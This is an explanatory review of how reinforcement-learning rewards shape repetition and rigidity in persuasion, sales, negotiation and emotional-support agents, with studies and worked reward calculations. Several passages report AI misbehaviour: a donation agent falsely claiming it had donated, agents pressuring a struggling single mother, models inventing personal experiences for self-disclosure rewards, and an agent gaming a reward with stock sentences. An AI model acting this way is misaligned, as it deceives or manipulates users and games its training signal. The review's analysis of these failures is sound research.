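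Earlier training may give an agent a habit of not repeating itself, because people rarely say the same sentence twice in a row. Suppose that once the agent has used the stock sentence, the starting model gives it a probability of only 2% on the next turn. If its reward is still 0.2 higher than that of the alternatives, the best policy at $\beta = 0.05$ raises that probability to 53%. Reinforcement learning overrides the good habit here because the reward doesn't depend on what the agent wrote before. The loops in the 2016 chatbots suggest that some starting models lack this habit.

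Rigidity depends on whether the agent can depart from its usual reply when the conversation calls for something else. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes a narrow default, meaning what a model does when nobody has specified a view, from a loss of the ability to adopt another view on request. A model could have a narrow default without losing that ability. For example, an assistant might suggest meat dishes until it learns that the user is vegan.

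One study trained models to favour one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism over collectivism, using multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. As training continued, they also became worse at following an explicit instruction to take the other side. Both effects also appeared under DPO and reinforcement learning, where a weaker KL penalty made the models harder to steer to the other side. This suggests that one-sided training can cause the problem regardless of the method.

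When the models failed to switch sides, they usually couldn't identify which answer matched the requested view. Only a small share of failures were refusals to follow the instruction. Further fine-tuning on identifying the matching answer restored much of the ability to switch and left the default mostly unchanged. However, the models in these tests were given an explicit description of the view to take. A shop owner gives no such instruction, so the agent has to infer from a remark about lunchtime orders that sympathy is no longer enough.

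## Do people respond worse to a repetitive agent?

There is little evidence on how real people respond to a repetitive agent. The noodle-shop owner who hangs up after the third identical reply is an invented example. In the sales study, the agent that repeated itself least sold slightly less than the full version, but the customers were simulated. A few studies involved real people, but most of them changed several things about the agent at once.

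### A donation appeal

Shi and colleagues came closest to a direct test. Their agents asked online workers to donate part of their $2 task payment to Save the Children. About 50 people talked to each version of the agent, then entered a donation in private and rated the conversation from 1 to 5. The agents ran on GPT-2, a 2019 model far weaker than current ones.

All the versions started from one baseline, which had learned to imitate human persuaders. Shi and colleagues added up to three parts:

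1. **Filter.** The agent drafts ten replies at each turn, and the filter removes those that repeat or contradict earlier ones.
2. **Imitator.** A human expert spent three hours marking which drafts were acceptable in ten conversations. A classifier learned from these choices and selects among the drafts that pass the filter.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** Training gave a reward of 10 to the reply that a human had actually written, 3 to an acceptable draft with a persuasion strategy such as an emotional appeal, 2 to other acceptable drafts, and -2 to repetitive or inconsistent ones.

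In the table, a dagger marks a score significantly better than the baseline's.

| Version | Avoiding repetition | Persuasiveness | Overall experience | Average donation | Share who donated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.17 | 2.33 | 3.61 | $0.33 | 50% |
| Filter | 3.25 | 2.73 | 3.75 | $0.38 | 57% |
| Filter and imitator | 3.78† | 2.72 | 4.11† | $0.62† | 72%† |
| Filter, imitator and reinforcement learning | 3.50 | 2.98† | 4.00 | $0.53† | 61% |

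Users found the version without reinforcement learning less repetitive than the version with it (3.78 against 3.50) and gave it more money ($0.62 against $0.53), but found it less persuasive (2.72 against 2.98). Shi and colleagues didn't test these two versions against each other. They tested each only against the baseline, using one-tailed tests, which can detect only an improvement. The results therefore don't show that less repetitive agents raise more money, or that people are poor judges of what persuades them.

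The differences between the two versions could easily be due to chance. The 95% range for the difference in the share of people who donated runs from 7 points in favour of reinforcement learning to 29 points against it. Establishing a gap of 11 points would take about 140 people per version, by the same rough calculation as for the sales agents. Shi and colleagues don't report how much the ratings and donations varied from person to person, but the significance levels put limits on it. If the variation was similar in every version, the gaps in repetition, persuasiveness and amount donated are each about one standard error, while a convincing difference needs to be about two.

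The comparison with the baseline is firmer. Adding the filter and the imitator improved both the repetition rating and the donations. But the imitator also determined which arguments the agent used, so the extra money may have come from better arguments. Adding the filter alone is the trial's closest test of repetition by itself. The repetition rating rose from 3.17 to 3.25 and the average donation by five cents, but neither change was significant. Perhaps a filter that compares words misses much of the repetition that people notice.

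The penalty for repetition also didn't help more of the agent's drafts pass the filter. With reinforcement learning, 84.4% passed, and without it 85.3% did. Shi and colleagues had earlier tried rewarding the drafts that the imitator would have selected, but the imitator was right only 79.4% of the time and tended to favour common sentences. To earn the reward, the agent produced common sentences all the time, so they dropped it.

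### Phone calls to hotel managers

Zeng and colleagues ran a far larger trial, on 9,653 real conversations. Fliggy's agent phones hotel managers and asks them to lower their room prices. It succeeded with 25.26% of its price requests, compared with 19.32% for the company's older system, which detects the intent behind what the manager says. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), and human staff succeed about 25% of the time.

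The agent's training did penalise repetition, along with a great many other things. Zeng and colleagues call their method REPO (Reward-Enhanced Policy Optimization). It starts from the reward model's score for a reply and scales it up or down:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{model}}\left(1 \pm \frac{E}{100}\right).$$

Here $E$ is the total of the points from the judge and the fixed rules, limited to between -100 and 100. The sign is plus when the reward model's score is positive and minus when it is negative, so that lost points always lower the reward. For example, the judge deducts 30 points when the agent keeps bargaining after the manager has agreed. With only that deduction, a reply that scores 2 gets a reward of $2 \times 0.7 = 1.4$, and a reply that scores -2 gets $-2 \times 1.3 = -2.6$.

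The penalty for repeating earlier wording can reduce a positive score to zero but not below. If the reward model gives a stock sentence a positive score, the penalty can cancel it, but the sentence is then at a disadvantage only if other replies score higher. In the Meituan study, by contrast, a reply that failed the checks scored -2.0 regardless of its other merits.

None of this shows how repetition affected the managers. Zeng and colleagues didn't report a repetition rate for either system, and the two systems differ in nearly everything else. The versions trained by other methods would have made a closer comparison, but they didn't meet the company's requirements for live calls.

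Most of the gain in success rate may come from a better opening line. Zeng and colleagues report that managers' response rate after the agent's first utterance, before it could repeat itself, rose from 46.72% to 58.86%. Dividing the success rate by this response rate gives 41% for the older system and 43% for the new one. If the extra managers who responded were as easy to persuade as the others, they would account for about five of the six points by which the success rate rose. This estimate is rough because the success rate counts price requests, and one call can include several.

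### Willingness to use the agent again

Repetition could matter more for whether people come back than for the outcome of one call. Zhan and colleagues studied 69 emotional-support conversations that users had rated afterwards. The higher the stickiness (the tendency to reuse a tactic, such as advice, in the next turn), the less strongly users agreed that they would use the agent again (rank correlation -0.287, p = 0.017).

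This is only a correlation, and a fragile one, so Zhan and colleagues overstate it when they call it "direct evidence" that repeating tactics has consequences. They tested eight correlations, pairing two measures of tactic variety with four ratings, and only this one was significant at the 5% level. It would not be significant after a standard correction for eight tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.006. Stickiness also correlated negatively with the other three ratings (between -0.155 and -0.177), which is mildly reassuring, but those ratings come from the same conversations. Even if the correlation is real, it accounts for only about 8% of the variation in users' rankings, and its 95% range runs from roughly -0.49 to -0.05.

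The 69 conversations come from a dataset described in *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025), which was collected from 109 employees of a large technology company. Each employee held at least five conversations with one of four agents, which ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2. Some employees probably contributed more than one of the 69 conversations, but an ordinary correlation test treats them all as independent. If one of the four agents repeated its tactics and also had other faults, that alone could produce the correlation. Long replies could also produce it, since length tends to raise stickiness and users may have tired of reading them.

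The rating also measures what participants said they would do, rather than what they did. Whether they came back would have revealed little, because they were paid $50 for completing five conversations and the surveys, and $10 for each extra conversation. *SENSE-7* reports that the question was whether they would use the agent again for the same task, so someone might have answered "no" because the problem was solved.

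A possibly more useful result from the same dataset is that a single turn users rated as poor was associated with a much lower empathy rating for the whole conversation. If the poor turn caused the lower rating, one stock sentence at the wrong moment could lower it as much as regular repetition would, while barely changing the average repetition rate.

### Arguing with a stubborn client

*Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models persuade simulated clients. Each client has a detailed personal profile that the persuading model can't see. A judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 9 on its quality, how well the arguments suit the client, and their effect on the client's views.

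In an experiment by Han and colleagues, five models spent six turns arguing against an opinion that the client had posted on a forum. The smaller models sometimes repeated similar arguments. Their conversations scored lower for quality and for how well they suited the client, but not always for effect. The researchers give no figures for this comparison and don't explain how they identified the repetition.

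This result may mean that repetition annoys readers without making an argument less persuasive. It may also come from the set-up, because the judge bases the effect score on the responses of the client, a language model playing someone who holds firmly to their opinions. Such a client might reject new arguments as readily as repeated ones.

Han and colleagues compared the simulated clients with people by having five participants and simulated versions of them debate the same persuader, in 50 conversations. The average effect score was 4.94 with the people and 4.77 with the simulated clients, and the correlation between the two was a moderate 0.45. But each conversation lasted only three turns, so the comparison can't show whether people would tolerate the same argument at turn six.

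The benchmark provides better evidence about rigidity. When Han and colleagues gave the persuading models the client's profile, the average effect score rose by 18%. Giving two of the models an unrelated profile helped little, so the gain came from accurate information about the client.

A counselling conversation in the paper shows that advice can be varied and still not fit the client. The client can't stop eating sweets. Qwen3-32B suggests keeping a food journal and setting rules, and she answers that she has tried both and always talks her way around the rules. It then recommends a grounding exercise, turning her attention to her surroundings after a meal. Both the advice and the wording are new, so a repetition check would pass the reply, but she says that the urge feels physical and that the exercise would be like "trying to stop a flood with a teacup".

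### Hearing the same message again

Psychologists who study repeated messages haven't found that repetition simply puts people off. *What Happens When Messages Are Repeated?* summarises a 1979 experiment by John Cacioppo and Richard Petty in which 193 students heard a well-argued case for more university funding one, three or five times. Some learned that the plan would not raise tuition fees, and others that it would add $70 a quarter. The students then rated their agreement on a 15-point scale and listed the thoughts they'd had while listening.

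Students agreed with the message most after hearing it three times, and less after five. Their negative thoughts became rarer and then more common. The number of arguments students remembered was almost unrelated to how much they agreed, so better recall alone doesn't explain the rise in agreement. Cacioppo and Petty concluded that moderate repetition gives people time to see the merits of an argument, but that too much makes them bored or feel pressured, and they begin to argue back.

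By this account, repeating a clear explanation of what the commission pays for might well help, but repeating "I completely understand your concern" would not, because it contains no argument for the owner to come to appreciate.

The students also couldn't reply to the recording. The noodle-shop owner raises a new objection before each reply, so a repeated sentence sounds familiar and also shows that the agent ignored the objection. The turning point might therefore come much earlier in a conversation than in a language laboratory, perhaps at the first repeat, but we can't tell from this experiment.

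Claypool et al. (2004) found that repetition made people examine arguments more closely when the topic mattered to them personally, and less closely when it didn't. An owner deciding whether to sign a contract has a personal stake, so a weak argument should become less persuasive each time the agent repeats it. Someone with little at stake might accept it.

In *Two faces of message repetition*, So and Song showed 845 people messages about limiting climate change to compare two explanations for the effects of repetition. One is that a familiar message is easier to process, which tends to make it more convincing, and the other is that people get tired of it. Which explanation worked better depended on how favourable people already were to the message. According to *Lessons learned*, from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the results differed by people's attitude to scientific authority.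 A sales agent mostly repeats itself to people who have just objected, and they are the less favourable audience.

Research doesn't provide a specific number of repeats, such as three, after which people respond worse. Koch (2017), in *A repetition-frequency-model of persuasive communication*, points out that most media researchers show people a message only once, although people meet the same message repeatedly in ordinary life. Skurka and Keating (2024), in *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time*, add that theories of repeated exposure have mostly failed to specify how negative reactions develop over time.

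### Persistence and the user's interests

All this suggests that an agent seeking agreement shouldn't repeat the same appeal after a refusal, though it doesn't rule out a second attempt. Fliggy's agent works roughly this way. If the manager's counter-offer is still too high after one attempt at persuasion, the agent is instructed to "try a second round with different arguments", and to end the call after two failures. If the manager would rather change the price without the agent's help, the agent may try once to talk them out of it.

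No single limit will suit everyone, though. Some of Shi and colleagues' users thought the appeal worked because the agent was "not pushy", while others thought it failed because it "didn't push hard for a donation".

Pushing can also work when it probably shouldn't. In one of the donation conversations, a user says she would give nothing because she is a single mother with a toddler, and it would take a lot more to make her take money from him for other people's children. The agent answers that it is more important to help a child than yourself, and soon asks how much she would like to give. She gives 50 cents, "because you are so consistent", and later gives the agent the highest score for avoiding repetition. Her donation counts as a success in the trial, and would also count as one under any reward based on donations.

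The price negotiations have the same limitation. In one of Zeng and colleagues' training examples, the agent asks a manager to cut a room's price to 83 yuan, and the manager asks whether that would leave any profit. The preferred reply begins, "Of course there would—please don't joke", and suggests 90 yuan. The instructions give the agent only the target price and the current price, not what the room costs to run. The success rate counts the manager's agreement, and Zeng and colleagues don't report whether the hotels that agreed earned more afterwards.

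Ψ-Bench goes further in one scenario, where the model asks a very busy friend for a favour. Han and colleagues instruct the model not to give up or accept an alternative, and the judge gives the top effect score only if the friend agrees to help at once and without reservations.

Repetition could make an agent both more persuasive and worse for the user. People are more inclined to believe a statement they have heard before, and *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility (2025)* reports that repetition also makes the person who says it seem more credible. Customers might therefore be more likely to believe a false claim like "lowest price in town" if a sales agent repeated it in every reply. Training the agent only on sales would then reinforce the repetition.

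An agent that avoids repetition can also mislead people. In one donation conversation, the user gave the version with only the filter five out of five for both avoiding repetition and consistency. When the user asked whether the agent had donated, it replied, "I have donated $1." The user said, "Alright well I'll do $1 too." The agent was a language model with no money to give, and Shi and colleagues didn't tell users that they had been talking to a chatbot until the end of the conversation.

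## Which training changes make replies less repetitive?

To make an agent less repetitive, four methods from 2026 reward it for varying its replies. Two reward different words, one rewards different conversational moves (such as a question after a turn of sympathy), and one rewards different kinds of answer. Several remedies described earlier don't reward variety directly. Separate normalisation changes the weight of each reward, OpenAI's safe-completion training rewards helpful refusals, and Baldo and colleagues penalise particular habits as they appear.

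### Rewarding different words

Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *PersuaRL*, trained an agent that sells motor insurance. One of its five rewards is

$$R_4 = 1 - J(\text{new reply}, \text{previous reply}),$$

where $J$ is the Jaccard ratio. An exact repeat scores 0, and a reply with entirely new words scores 1. This reward makes up 15% of the total.

Suppose the noodle-shop agent has just used its stock sentence, and the owner has mentioned the shop's only cook. A paraphrase of that sentence, "Your worry makes perfect sense to me. Whatever would be useful, just ask," scores 0.92. A much more useful reply, "How many lunch orders can your cook handle? You can cap orders at that number," gets the same score.

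The same thing happens in a conversation that Kirti and colleagues print. Three replies in a row end by promising that the customer will drive "worry-free every day", have "complete peace of mind" and stay "worry-free on the road". The first two replies share only four of their 38 distinct words, so the second would score 0.89. The reward doesn't penalize the third reply for repeating "worry-free" because it compares each reply only with the previous one. The replies do answer the customer's questions, so only the reassurance is formulaic.

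The reward has little influence on wording because reinforcement learning trains only a selector, which chooses whether to use each of four helper models, giving 16 possible combinations. The helpers cover the user's intent, mood, key terms and a suitable persuasion strategy. A separate model writes the reply, and it learns by imitating a dataset in which the agents repeat themselves. In one sample conversation, three replies in a row tell the customer that they can manage their policy "with just a few clicks".

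Kirti and colleagues tested a reward that penalises repetition between replies. When they removed it, distinct-2 fell from 0.991 to 0.989, and a model with only supervised fine-tuning also scored 0.991. But the study calculates distinct-2 for each reply separately and then averages the results, so the measure can't detect repetition between replies. Removing the reward also made replies less similar to the reference replies (ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words, fell from 0.609 to 0.571), so the reward may have helped in some other way.

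Annotators rated the full system much more persuasive than the fine-tuned model, at 4.23 against 2.86 out of 5 for the version based on Qwen. They didn't rate a version without the repetition reward. The users' lines also came from fixed dialogues, so the lines didn't depend on what the agent wrote. In one dialogue, the customer calls the price "a bit higher than I expected", although the agent hasn't quoted one.

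Word variety is a poor measure of rigidity, as a test on tourism conversations shows. When a user asked what facilities a beach resort had, the insurance agent offered "comprehensive coverage options" for the stay. Distinct-2, which measures word variety, was still 0.985 to 0.987 on these conversations.

Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, give the repetition reward more force in training a negotiating agent. They apply it to the model that writes the replies, and they multiply instead of adding:

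$$\text{reward} = \text{progress} \times (1 - \text{bigram overlap with the previous reply}).$$

A judge model scores progress towards the agent's goal from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no change. If all the drafts for a turn make similar progress, a score for following the agent's plan replaces the progress score. An exact repeat scores 0, even if it works. A near-copy of the stock sentence, "I understand your concern, and I'm here to help with whatever you need", keeps 44% of its progress score. The full paraphrase shares no bigrams with the stock sentence, so it keeps all of its score. If the paraphrase achieves nothing, it gets 0.5, and a reply that persuades the owner gets more, so the incentive to respond to the owner comes from the progress score.

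### Rewarding different moves

Zhan and colleagues, who measured how often supporters reuse a tactic, also developed a training method to reduce this. They call it MINT (Multi-turn Inter-tactic Novelty Training), and it has five steps:

1. The agent drafts eight replies to a recorded emotional-support conversation.
2. The taggers label each sentence of a draft with any of the ten tactics it contains.
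3. A program converts the labels into a profile, which gives each tactic's share of the total. It first adds 0.1 to every count so that no share is zero.
4. It measures how far the draft's profile $Q$ is from the profile $P$ of the supporter's previous turn, using the KL divergence with a cap of 5:

$$D = \min\left(\sum_{k=1}^{10} Q(k)\,\log\frac{Q(k)}{P(k)},\; 5\right).$$

5. It rescales this novelty score to run from 0 to 1 across the eight drafts, does the same with a quality score, and adds the two. Drafts of more than 200 tokens lose part of the total.

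The quality score comes from PsychoCounsel, a reward model trained on over 36,000 pairs of counselling replies.

The stock sentence in the noodle-shop call contains validation and an offer of assistance. Each of these has a share of 1.1/3, or 0.367, and each of the other eight tactics has 0.1/3, or 0.033. If the next reply contains one question and one piece of information instead, those two tactics have the large shares, and

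$$D = 2 \times 0.367 \ln\frac{0.367}{0.033} + 2 \times 0.033 \ln\frac{0.033}{0.367} \approx 1.60.$$

The table compares four possible replies to the owner's remark about the cook. The quality scores are invented, and for simplicity the rescaling covers only these four replies.

| Draft | Word reward ($R_4$) | Tactics | $D$ | Quality | MINT total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your worry makes perfect sense to me. Whatever would be useful, just ask." | 0.92 | Validation, assistance | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
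| "I'm so sorry to hear that. You're going to do great." | 0.91 | Emotional expression, empowerment | 1.60 | 0 | 1.0 |
| "That's a fair worry. How many lunch orders can your cook handle?" | 0.96 | Validation, questioning | 0.80 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| "How many lunch orders can your cook handle? You can cap orders at that number." | 0.92 | Questioning, information | 1.60 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The word reward gives the four drafts nearly the same score. MINT gives the paraphrase no credit for novelty, but it gives the cheerful second draft as much credit as the most useful one. Although Zhan and colleagues write that MINT credits variety only when it is "genuinely supportive", their pseudocode adds the quality and novelty scores. The cheerful draft therefore scores higher than the paraphrase despite having the lowest quality.

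Like stickiness, the novelty score looks back only one turn, so an agent could keep earning it by alternating between sympathy and advice.

### What MINT changed

Zhan and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and tested them on 315 turns from 50 conversations between people. A judge model rated each reply for empathy from 1 to 5. For comparison, they trained some versions on the quality score alone and others on that score plus a bonus for keeping the choice of each next word varied.

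| Version | Empathy (1.7B) | Tactics per reply (1.7B) | Stickiness (1.7B) | Empathy (4B) | Tactics per reply (4B) | Stickiness (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.60 | 4.49 | 0.51 | 3.75 | 4.65 | 0.57 |
| Untrained, told which tactics it had used | 3.89 | 3.63 | 0.40 | 3.78 | 4.54 | 0.40 |
| Quality only | 4.42 | 6.43 | 0.65 | 4.62 | 6.58 | 0.67 |
| Quality and varied words | 4.38 | 5.85 | 0.63 | 4.58 | 5.57 | 0.57 |
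| Quality and new tactics (MINT) | 4.54 | 5.04 | 0.51 | 4.67 | 4.67 | 0.42 |
| Quality and many tactics per reply | 3.56 | 8.57 | 0.86 | 3.49 | 8.83 | 0.86 |

Training on quality alone made the replies more empathetic but raised stickiness in both models. With the bonus for varied words added, stickiness was 0.63 in the smaller model, well above its level before training, and 0.57 in the larger one, the same as before training. Neither method made the models vary their tactics more than they had at the start.

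MINT raised empathy by an average of 25.3% over the untrained models and cut stickiness by 26.3% in the 4B model. Training on the quality score alone raised empathy by 23%, which accounts for most of the gain. In the 1.7B model, MINT prevented the increase in stickiness that came with training on quality, but did not reduce it below its level before training. Telling the untrained models which tactics they had already used lowered stickiness to 0.40 in both, although the abstract says that MINT beat every alternative on both measures. Those versions scored much lower than MINT on empathy.

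At each turn of the test, the model continued a conversation in which a human supporter had written the earlier replies. In the examples that Zhan and colleagues print, stickiness is the share of the human supporter's previous tactics that the model reused, and the overall figures are presumably calculated the same way. The test therefore doesn't show whether a trained agent repeats its own tactics. Zhan and colleagues considered a live test, but it would have required people to share distressing experiences with an AI.

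The number of tactics in a reply affects stickiness here too. The smaller quality-only model used an average of 6.43 of the ten tactics per reply. Choosing that many at random would give a stickiness of 0.64, and the model's was 0.65. Its replies had grown from 70 words to 199, which left more room for tactics. With MINT, the smaller model used about five tactics per reply, and its stickiness of 0.51 was again close to random choice. Only the larger model had a lower stickiness than random choice would give, at 0.42 compared with 0.47. This comparison is rough because some tactics are more common than others.

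The printed replies suggest that MINT sometimes varies its replies without responding to what the user said. In one conversation, the user thanks the supporter and finds it comforting that some options fit a busy schedule. The smaller MINT model replies that it can see "how frustrating it feels to feel stuck in this cycle". Its replies in all three printed conversations also contain "You're not alone in this". Comparing each reply with the previous turn can't catch this repetition if the phrase appears only once per conversation. However, MINT gave less unsolicited advice than the quality-only version, with ratings of 1.19 and 1.11 compared with 1.54 and 1.73 on a scale where 1 means none.

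Models rewarded for using many tactics within a single reply used almost nine of the ten every time, and their empathy scores fell below those of the untrained models. The judge also rated them far higher for talking about themselves, at 3.60 and 4.23 out of 5, compared with about 1.1 before training. One of the ten tactics is self-disclosure, such as "I've had that happen to me before too", and a language model that uses it is likely to be making up the experience.

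### Rewarding different kinds of answer

An agent can change both its wording and its tactics and still suggest the same solution to everyone. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MODA (mode-conditioned diversity alignment), which trains one model to give several different answers to the same message. The instructions assign it a number, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6", with no description of the role. Each role writes an answer, and its diversity score is the distance in meaning to the most similar of the other five:

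$$d_i = \min_{j \neq i} \frac{1 - e_i \cdot e_j}{2}.$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of answer $i$. If two roles give identical answers, both get a diversity score of zero, however different the other four are.

Unlike MINT, MODA gives an answer its diversity score only if a reward model rates the answer above a threshold. MODA sets this threshold for each prompt using five answers from the original model. The cheerful reply to the noodle-shop owner would get no diversity score if it fell below the threshold.

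A Qwen3-8B model trained with MODA gave 40 different shades in 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue", up from 18 before training. On a set of open-ended prompts, the average distance in meaning between its answers rose from 0.132 to 0.482. Without a role number, the model gives one ordinary answer, and in this mode its average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%.

Both parts of the reward, quality and diversity, mattered. Training only on quality gave less varied answers than the original model gave with role numbers. Training only on diversity gave the most varied answers, but accuracy with the roles fell sharply. Adding the two scores without a gate also reduced accuracy with the roles when diversity had a large weight.

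Even with the gate, training for variety had drawbacks. Before training, the model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times it was asked for a book that often appears on lists of top books. After training, the six roles named six different books, but one was a recent Michael Connelly thriller, a doubtful fit for the question. Three of the six titles contained the word "night" and a fourth contained "midnight", a repetition that a measure of distance in meaning can easily miss. When the model reasoned before answering, its quality score on one test of varied answers fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

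Training for variety can create a stock phrase. A different model, GLM-4-9B, learned to begin answers with preambles such as "As a model...". *Forty Shades of Blue* attributes this to a reward model that favours long answers. Deleting the preambles raised its score on that test from about 2.7 to 3.3, still below the original model's 4.14.

The reported benchmarks use single prompts, so they don't test how MODA affects a conversation. For a sales call, a developer would have to decide when the agent changes roles. Keeping one role for the whole call might not reduce repetition within it. Changing roles every turn could make the agent contradict itself, for instance by recommending a three-month contract and then a yearly one. The agent could use the ordinary mode, without a role, for facts such as the commission rate.

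### Does variety make an agent more responsive?

| Method | What the reply must differ from | How an agent could vary without responding |
|---|---|---|
| PersuaRL | The words of the previous reply | Paraphrase the same sympathy |
| MINT | The tactics of the previous turn | Switch to any other tactic, whatever the user needs |
| MODA | Five other answers to the same message | Give an unusual answer that suits this user less well |

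These variety rewards don't measure whether a reply suits the user, so each method needs another reward for that. PersuaRL has one for relevance to the user's latest message, while MINT and MODA rely on reward models that score quality. If those models give high scores to generic sympathy, a variety reward will produce many versions of it.

MODA could help less directly if the agent drafted an answer in each of the six roles and sent the one that best addressed the remark about the cook. *Forty Shades of Blue* suggests ranking the answers with a quality model. Picking a role at random each turn would make the replies more varied, but they wouldn't depend any more on the owner's objection. With ranking, the agent has to write six answers per turn instead of one, and the method works only if the ranking model can recognise a responsive answer.

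### When the agent should repeat itself

Some repetition is required. Suppose the delivery platform's contract has a minimum term of three months, and company rules require the agent to say so every time it invites the owner to sign. Each of the methods above would give the agent some incentive to omit the warning the second time.

If two consecutive replies have 24 distinct words each and share only the 12 words of the warning, their Jaccard ratio is 12/36. In PersuaRL's formula, repeating the warning would lower the reward by 0.05, a third of the 0.15 available. In the negotiating agent's formula, it would remove about half the reward. In the sales study by Yang and colleagues, penalties override style rewards, so a repeated warning that triggered the repetition penalty would get no credit for style. With MODA, a role that left out the warning might gain diversity by differing from the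 other five.

MINT would treat a repeated warning like any other repeated information. This matters in emotional support, where someone who mentions suicidal thoughts twice may need a crisis line's number both times.

The check that Shi and colleagues built for donation appeals lets an agent repeat information the user has just asked for. This exception does not cover a compulsory warning, which has to appear even if nobody asks for it. A developer could remove the required text before measuring repetition, much as MODA removes a model's private reasoning before comparing answers, and use a separate check to penalise replies that omit the warning. If the warning still counted as repetition, the penalty for omitting it would have to exceed what the agent gained by omitting it, which is 0.05 in one of the two worked examples and about half the reward in the other.
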